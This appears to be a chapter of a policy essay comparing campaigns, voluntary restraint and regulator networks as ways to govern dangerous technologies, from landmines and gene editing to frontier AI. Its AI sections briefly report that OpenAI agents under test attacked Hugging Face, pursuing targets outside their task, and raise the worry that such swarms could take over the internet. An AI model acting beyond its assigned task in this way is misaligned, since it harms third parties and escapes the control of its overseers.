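**Autonomous weapons.** The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same consensus forum that the landmine campaigners abandoned. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed further work by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials called on states to open treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a think tank that cosponsored the event. Even if states agreed to negotiate there, any member could still block the text. Campaigners could pursue a treaty outside the convention,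 as Canada did in 1996, but the leading developers of the weapons probably wouldn't join.

Across the four campaigns, success is more closely linked to the weapon's low military value than to public sympathy. Rich armies could do without landmines, but every nuclear power thinks it needs its deterrent, and several states expect autonomous weapons to decide future wars.

### When the threat came back

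In 2025 and 2026 some governments decided they could no longer do without weapons they had given up. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and UN News (2025) reported that they cited the change in their security since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

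These withdrawals will probably lead to larger stockpiles of mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's mines alone would equal more than a quarter of all those that parties have destroyed since the treaty began.

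Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice, but a state at war remains bound until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. According to the 2026 edition, Ukraine has been using and producing mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped by drones.

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, states stop debating a norm once it reaches the third stage, when they follow it out of habit. The landmine ban had reached that stage only in countries that did not expect an invasion. Finland and Poland debated the ban, and their parliaments voted to leave the treaty.

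The norm did not collapse, however, as it does in the ten-state model when the first state changes its mind and leaves. There, the tenth state follows because it no longer has nine partners, then the ninth, until nobody is left. The treaty had 166 parties before the withdrawals. Five left and Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, so 162 remain. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, so a dangerous neighbour is not enough by itself to make a state leave. The governments that left gave notice and waited for their withdrawal to take effect instead of laying mines in secret, and even Ukraine looked for a legal argument.

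Restraint among some non-members has weakened too. Florini observed in 2000 that several mine producers outside the treaty had stopped exporting. A state can end such a moratorium without notice if it rests on opinion alone. The United States stopped exporting in 1992, but in late 2024 it announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

### Campaigns on advanced AI

AI campaigners are trying to persuade governments to give up something far more valuable than landmines. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Later appeals have addressed governments more directly.

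The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross, with robust enforcement. They left the exact limits to negotiation but gave examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Two days later, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

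A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The range of signatories made it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of one political camp.

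In July 2026 employees of AI companies followed with their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Insiders play the role of the local group in Keck and Sikkink's account, because they have evidence that outsiders lack. Their employers also depend on them, which gives them a kind of leverage that celebrities do not have.

Governments have responded mainly with statements. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for its "responsible pacing". His wording is similar to that of the employees' letter, but this does not show that the letter influenced him. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States is a critical state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense because it has most of the world's AI computing power, so a declaration by 22 other countries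 does little to restrain development. Finland's role also calls for caution, because the country had left the landmine treaty eight months earlier. A government can sincerely support one restraint while dropping another that it thinks it can no longer accept.

The subject matter has also made campaigning on AI harder. Landmine campaigners could show people who had lost their legs, while the worst harms that AI campaigners describe have not happened. This disadvantage may be shrinking as incidents link harm more directly to AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running.

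In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the September speeches, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems, hold companies and their executives legally liable, halt the most dangerous capabilities and exclude unsafe firms from its market. These measures all require states to use their legal powers. The campaign therefore seeks government action, and its organisers do not present persuasion as a replacement for it.

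### Whom the campaigners answer to

If campaigns do influence governments, it matters who runs them, and nobody elected the landmine campaigners. In *Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, the legal scholar Kenneth Anderson denies that the treaty process made international law more democratic. He thinks it helped a transnational elite grow at the expense of real democracy, which he believes can only be local. Beier also doubts that the campaign was broad enough to be called an expression of global civil society, and points out that people from many of the most heavily mined areas were not heard.

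Scholte's *Civil Society and Democracy in Global Governance* (2001) adds that participants in such groups come disproportionately from rich Northern countries and the middle classes, and that their leaders may be self-selected. Groups in poorer countries can end up with Western funding, Western methods and little contact with the communities they describe. In mine clearance and aid to victims, for example, five donors provided 62% of international funding in 2024. International NGOs handled 67% of that funding, while national NGOs received only 2% directly.

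Amoore and Langley (2004) raise a different objection in *Ambiguities of global civil society*, arguing that civil society is itself a means of governing people and can exclude as well as empower. One of their examples is the voluntary groups that formed in the English countryside to keep out centres for asylum seekers. These groups met every formal test of civil society, as does CitizenGo, a conservative campaigning organisation with 18 million members which, according to Hall and colleagues, copies the methods of progressive groups. Anyone who wants campaigns to have more influence over governments has to accept that some of it will go to causes they dislike.

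The usual reply is that campaigners offer a voice and do not rule. Scholte writes that they can educate the public, give a hearing to people whom officials overlook, prompt debate, and scrutinize decisions that would otherwise escape notice. The landmine case supports the reply fairly well, because elected governments could still refuse what the campaigners wanted. Campaigners pressed for the ban, but governments signed it, and five elected parliaments, including Finland's, later took their countries out of it over the campaigners' objections.

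Campaigners exercise power when they choose which danger gets attention, even if somebody else takes the final vote, and they can choose wrongly. In 1995 Greenpeace continued its campaign against sinking the Brent Spar oil installation after independent analyses had found that the environmental effects would be negligible, and Shell still gave way. Florini argues that campaigns keep their influence only as long as they keep their credibility. That does discipline campaigners, but only after they have made a mistake. If few outsiders understand a technology, an error or exaggeration could go unnoticed for years.

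### Which jobs campaigns can do

Of the six jobs of government, campaigns are best at agenda-setting. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2011) credits NGOs with first raising the issue of landmines, and Florini says much the same about Transparency International and corruption. Campaigns may well do this job better than a world government would, since officials have little reason to publicise dangers they have failed to control.

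Campaigns propose rules and shame governments that resist them, but only states can turn a proposal into law. The resulting rules are likely to be strict and to leave out the countries that matter most.

Campaign groups also help with verification. An offshoot of the landmine campaign has monitored compliance since 1999, and other groups use satellites and drones to watch for illegal fishing and deforestation. But these groups can only verify what outsiders can see. The landmine monitors could tell that Ukraine was using mines but said in 2025 that the scale was unclear. Satellite images can show a new data centre but not which model is being trained inside, and campaign groups have no right to inspect it.

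Campaigns are weakest at enforcement. They can drive away a company's customers, and in the 1990s they led some Western firms to stop doing business in Burma, now Myanmar. Even so, the army there has increased its use of landmines in the past two years. Sanctions and aid cuts hurt more, but governments impose those.

Campaigners also cannot settle disputes. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border, which Cambodia denied. More than a year later, the monitors still listed the alleged mine use as reported but unconfirmed. They could publish both accounts but had no power to summon witnesses or bind either government to a finding.

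Campaigners can ask the questions needed to hold those responsible to account, but whether anyone has to answer depends on courts, parliaments and a free press. These are least available in the countries where a danger would be easiest to hide.

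## Voluntary restraint by scientists and companies

The people who build a dangerous technology can limit it more directly than campaigners, because they can decide not to build it. They usually learn of the danger first, and they can stop without a vote or treaty. But their restraint tends to last only as long as anyone who abandoned it would lose more than they gained.

Scientists in a small field can lose a great deal by breaking its norms. A biologist needs grants, a university post, journals that will publish and colleagues who will share materials, and the people who control these things can withhold them. Insurers have similar power over industry. In the 1950s, American utilities held back from building nuclear power stations partly because private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per reactor. In 1957 Congress weakened this private restraint, which had been working,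 by providing up to $500 million of public cover and capping liability.

Restraint holds when a laboratory expects to lose more from a forbidden experiment than it would gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the experiment is worth $1 million to a laboratory, which has a 50% chance of being caught by colleagues and would then lose $5 million in grants. The expected loss is $2.5 million, more than the experiment is worth. If secrecy cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the expected loss falls to $0.5 million and the laboratory gains by going ahead. A new entrant with no grants has nothing to lose, and if the prize is $1 billion, no research funder can threaten a big enough loss. Shared norms also help, because a scientist who thinks the experiment is wrong wants it less, and colleagues who agree are more likely to report it.

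### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

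The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required tighter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. For some work, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

Any good molecular biology laboratory could have broken the pause, but as far as anyone knows, none did. The field was small, its leading figures had signed the letter, and laboratories lost little by waiting seven months because their competitors were waiting too. Most American laboratories also depended on federal grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which began requiring grantees to follow safety guidelines in June 1976. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's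 approval.

Law only partly replaced voluntary restraint. Britain required scientists to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA experiments from 1978, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977. Congress debated several bills but passed none, so compliance with the NIH guidelines remained voluntary for American companies. The pause also did not restrain governments working in secret. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was starting a hidden programme that would apply the same techniques to biological weapons.

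### The edited twins

The organisers of an international summit in Washington declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV.

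The gatekeepers who had mattered in 1974 had little control over this experiment. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money and that his team had forged an ethics approval. He was on unpaid leave from his university, which said it had not known about the work. Several scientists in the United States had heard of the plan, and some had advised against it, but none of them made it public. Although they shared the norm he was breaking, they had no obvious place to report him.

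Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003 but set no penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan under a general law against practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime from March 2021, with up to seven years in prison. The norm still had some force after the breach, because other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously and no journal published it. But the embryo-editing startups that have since looked for permissive countries raise money from investors, who may care less than a funding agency about other biologists' opinions.

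### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for the attempt. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work.

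No laboratory yet knows how to build a mirror cell, so nobody can defect, and the 38 scientists thought such a cell was at least a decade away. Restraint therefore requires little sacrifice, as it did in 1974, and no company has built a business on mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules, however, may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would make such drugs cheaper to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. When scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, they disagreed about how much of the preparatory work to stop.

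Public law has lagged behind the scientists. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the international community still had no plan for the risk.

### What AI companies promised

AI developers differ from the Asilomar biologists mainly in how much they can earn. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may manage to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

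In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches the companies' publications for evidence that they had kept their commitments. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they publish.

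| Assessment | What it scored | Sample and method | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators, evidence to the end of 2024 | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI), mean 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | What the post-Seoul frameworks commit companies to | 12 companies, 65 weighted criteria | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% |
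| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in general | 9 companies, 37 indicators, grades from 7 reviewers, evidence to 3 June 2026 | F (Mistral, 0.33) to C+ (Anthropic, 2.66), where an A is worth 4 |

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. A zero may reflect secrecy more than neglect, since Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had disclosed. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. This is consistent with restraint working best in a small group whose members know each other, but these companies are also among the richest and can afford the most safety staff. The study cannot show what any of them would have done without the pledge.

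The Seoul frameworks received low scores for how little companies promised, and the scores don't measure whether companies kept those promises. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in commitments about important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies also judge risk relative to what competitors are doing, so standards could slip across the whole industry. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

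Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and only Meta's rose. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

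The institute is not a neutral grader, since one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence. The weakened pause pledges are better evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The pledges were also among the most expensive promises to keep.

### A live test: pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

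His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to taking only the first whatever its rivals did, which was to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, depended on other companies in democratic countries and on government help with legal obstacles. The third depended on authoritarian governments as well. Starting with outside access makes some sense, because rivals like those in the two-state race may hold back once each can see what the other is doing.

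OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said his company would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman had already told an interviewer that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed pacing, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

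Governments were less receptive. President Trump was not interested in a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry called the appeal "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, add that the industry had not agreed on what to measure. A company could pace the abilities of its models, the computing power it uses or the share of its staff working on new systems, and might look restrained by one measure while moving quickly by another. The employees' letter, which by then had nearly 1,400 signatures, had asked for tools to settle such questions, but Singer notes that the science of verification is still at an early stage.

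CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data and model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators have less freedom, and some need approval before they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and both still choose who reviews them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the labs have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

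Trump, who opposed new rules, also turned to pledges. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external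 auditors.

On 30 November Anthropic went further than its September promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and reported that the company had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it in research on more capable successors.

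Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, so they are better evidence of restraint than a signature. They are also modest, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own delay was between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei writes that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

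OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI has also published figures on how well its base models predict text and suggested them as a measure for pacing AI development, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Such a measure would begin to fill the gap that Leicht and Singer identified if other companies adopted it and outsiders could check the numbers.

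### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise among rivals to produce less or delay production looks much like a cartel. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

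On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will probably need more evidence, because American courts do not treat similar public statements as proof of an agreement. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious. Lawfare had already argued that uncertainty about antitrust law, real or perceived, discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) raises the same concern about joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, all much milder measures than a pause.

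An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows where the legal risk is greatest. It describes four ways to make developers stop when a model shows dangerous abilities:

1. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause together.
3. They hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any member's model fails.
4. The law requires tests and pauses.

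Voluntary restraint creates antitrust risk mostly when companies bind each other without government involvement. A company that stops alone has made no agreement with its rivals, and one that stops because a statute requires it is obeying the law. Asilomar was closer to a mutual agreement than to a company stopping alone, but the biologists were postponing experiments, not withholding a product from customers. The White House accord gives its signatories political cover by committing them to meet regularly and set safety standards, but it is not a law and cannot exempt them from the Sherman Act. Leicht warns that a president who dislikes a slowdown could use antitrust law to stop one. An antitrust waiver or clearer guidance would help, but companies would then rely on government backing to restrain themselves.

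### Is soft law faster?

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach have made the best-known general case for soft law. They argue that new technologies change faster than legislatures and treaty conferences can act, but that scientists, companies and officials can adopt a code quickly, apply it across borders and revise it when the facts change. They concede that such codes are hard to enforce. In 2015 they proposed a coordinating committee for each emerging technology to track the codes and point out gaps.

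Asilomar supports the claim about speed, since biologists went from a pause to agreed rules in seven months. But governments adopted the Chernobyl notification convention five months after the accident and signed the landmine treaty 14 months after Canada's invitation. Treaties are slow mainly when important states disagree, and a voluntary code does not resolve that disagreement. The companies at Seoul could sign quickly partly because each would write its own framework.

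Voluntary rules are easy to revise, which has helped in one case and hurt in another. From 1978 the NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. A treaty might have kept the strict version in force for decades. The four AI companies loosened their pledges to pause while their models were becoming more capable. These companies were setting their own limits, whereas the NIH was a public funder with no product to sell.

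Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, each large developer still writes its own safety framework, but the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and keeps a separate scaling policy of its own.

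## Networks of regulators and technical standards

Regulators can revoke a company's licence for breaking their rules, whereas a company that breaks its own pledge may face only criticism. Regulators from different countries can also agree on a common rule that each then enforces at home. Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known case that much of the world can be governed this way.

Carnegie's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000) summarises her starting point, a 1997 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Slaughter argued that globalisation was not making the state disappear. The state was separating into its working parts, and courts, regulators and legislatures were dealing directly with their counterparts abroad. Slaughter, in *An Effective World Order*, sorts the networks they form by what they do:

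- Information networks share data, methods and training. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, offered foreign regulators more than 20 courses.
- Harmonisation networks write common rules.
- Enforcement networks help their members catch people who break the law across borders.

Officials in all these networks rely on soft power when dealing with each other, but they can use hard power in their own countries. An American inspector, for example, can only try to persuade a Mexican inspector, who can then fine a Mexican factory if persuaded. Slaughter (2004) concludes in *Disaggregated Sovereignty* that networks can legislate, administer and adjudicate much as a world government would, but "without the form" of one.

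Officials keep their word partly because they repeatedly meet the same few colleagues and want to be trusted. But networks rarely expel members, because governments fear retaliation and the countries with the weakest regulators are often the ones whose help a network most needs. Slaughter puts more hope in admission, since a country may reform to join. She acknowledges that her evidence is clusters of examples rather than a systematic test.

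Her account of antitrust law also shows why a powerful country might prefer a network to a treaty. The United States disagreed with important trading partners about how strict competition law should be and had much to lose in treaty negotiations, so it promoted a network instead. The network let it spread its own approach without being outvoted.

### Whom the officials answer to

Slaughter takes seriously the charge that networks are unaccountable, but she asks to whom they should be accountable. A bank supervisor answers to one country, while the network's rules affect many, and what suits that country may hurt the others.

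In *A Just World Order*, Slaughter (2004) reviews critics' objections to networks of regulators. Officials who share a profession may treat political choices as technical ones, and they meet in private. The American consumer group Public Citizen complained that industry dominated many of the working groups harmonising product standards, and that the groups' decisions could weaken protections at home. Publishing documents helps only people who know that a decision is coming, and it can make the officials easier for lobbyists to reach. Strong countries can keep weak ones out of a network or out of the small committee that runs it.

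One proposed remedy would apply American procedural law to such talks, so officials would have to publish a proposal and take comments before agreeing to it abroad. Slaughter also wants legislators to form their own networks, and officials everywhere to follow common norms, such as giving affected countries a hearing and respecting reasonable differences between national laws.

Most of these remedies make officials answer to their own citizens. They would have done little for Swedish farmers in 1986, since the officials who mattered worked in Moscow. Only the common norms would protect foreigners, and those depend on the officials' goodwill. Kenneth Anderson, who also criticised the landmine treaty as undemocratic, described Slaughter's networks as an attempt at "global governance without actual global governance". In *The On-Going Debate Over Transnational Governmental Regulatory Networks,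 Global Governance, and Legitimacy* (Opinio Juris, 2009), he stands by that criticism but sees virtues in networks with limited ambitions.

### From a meeting in Basel to national law

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks that hold less capital can lend more cheaply, so in the 1980s each country had a reason to let its own banks hold little of it. A bank's failure could then spread to banks abroad.

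In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint capital standard. Other countries could see that their banks might have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The Basel Committee published a draft for comment that December and adopted a final version, the Basel Accord, in July 1988.

The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country did not count. A bank with $100 billion of company loans therefore needed $8 billion of capital, but only $4 billion if the loans were mortgages instead.

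The accord itself had no legal force. American bank regulators wrote it into their own rules in 1989, using powers Congress had already given them, so the Senate had no treaty to vote on. The European Community passed directives the same year, which its members turned into national law. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it, although most had no seat on the committee.

Slaughter describes a small club whose members each sent at most two people to meetings four times a year. Members held each other to their agreements only through monitoring and peer pressure. She answers the charge of technocracy by noting that many countries deliberately keep their central bankers out of politics at home, and asks why they should face more political control abroad.

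The 2008 financial crisis weakened that defence. *Making Transnational Networks More Accountable* (2009) reports that critics blamed loose, non-binding standards that left national regulators considerable leeway. It also warns that the financial industry could capture the networks, so that regulators would serve the firms they regulate. The committee responded in 2010 by raising the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and adding a further buffer of 2.5%.

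Members have not always followed the tougher rules. In 2014 the committee's reviewers rated the European Union's version "materially non-compliant", but the Union faced no penalty. The committee finished the last part of the package in 2017, and American regulators proposed their version only in 2023. Although peer pressure had done much to change the rules, it did not keep the American regulators from retreating in 2024 after a strong campaign by domestic banks.

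### From peer review to costlier finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 governments created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Officials from other countries review a government's laws and how well they work, but FATF has no inspectors who visit banks. It publishes a grey list of countries that fall short but have promised to fix the problems, and a blacklist of those that are not cooperating.

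Kenya is not a member of FATF but belongs to a regional partner body, which published a critical evaluation of the country in 2022. Countries in this position usually get about a year to improve. FATF put Kenya on the grey list in February 2024. According to Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose*, FATF's main complaint was that Kenya failed to prosecute cases effectively.

Grey-listing does not formally restrict anyone's payments. The pressure comes from foreign banks, especially those that handle international payments for smaller banks in the listed country:

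1. The foreign bank reclassifies the country as riskier.
2. It asks for more documents and holds up more payments for checks.
3. It raises its charges, cuts credit or drops customers that no longer justify the cost.
4. Businesses in the listed country pay more for finance, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform.

Banks are cautious because one that handles a risky client badly can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments.

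Economists have tried to measure the effect of gray-listing. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied all kinds of foreign investment and lending and reviewed earlier work by Kudrle, Morse, and Collin and colleagues. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the listing from what investors had already done during the evaluation.

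| Study | Sample | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly payments between countries, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received |
| Morse (2019) | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Growth of bank inflows about 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
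| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking, capital-flow and currency data | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies that being listed reduces inflows by $1.9 billion a quarter, while the newer estimate implies a reduction of $325 million to $650 million. The newer estimate is probably closer to the effect of the listing itself, since FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may avoid anyway. But it leaves out any money that investors withdrew during the evaluation because they expected a listing. Leaving the list restores only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

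These studies measure the harm that listing does to countries, not its effect on money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results do not show whether laundering falls. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance, where they pass laws that change little in practice.

FATF and the Basel Committee both rely on peer review, but a country that gets a bad review from FATF can lose access to foreign money. FATF has only 40 members, yet about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Non-members follow them because they need banks in member countries. Private banks impose the penalty, and the threat of fines from national regulators keeps them strict. This system did not need a world government, but persuasion alone would not have been enough to make countries comply.

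The same mechanism is weak against powerful states and against those that are already isolated. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF never listed it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. North Korea is on the blacklist and has kept building nuclear weapons; it is already so isolated that it has little to lose from further exclusion.

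### What exists for AI

Governments and companies have set up comparable arrangements for AI, but so far with little of FATF's leverage.

| Arrangement | What it has produced | Who takes part | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Joint tests of AI models and shared testing methods | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States at its launch | Nothing |
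| G7 Hiroshima code and OECD reporting framework | Eleven recommended actions for developers (2023) and a public questionnaire (2025) | Companies and other organisations that volunteer, 20 of them in the first round | Nothing, though anyone can see who has not reported |
| Technical standards bodies, such as ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI inside an organisation | National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, with many company experts | They may lose customers or find it harder to show that they comply with a law |

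Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing advanced AI in 2023, and an international network of such institutes followed in November 2024. By mid-2025 its members had run three rounds of joint tests, the third on AI agents. The network is an information network in Slaughter's sense. It can help a Japanese tester learn from a British one, but it has no power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

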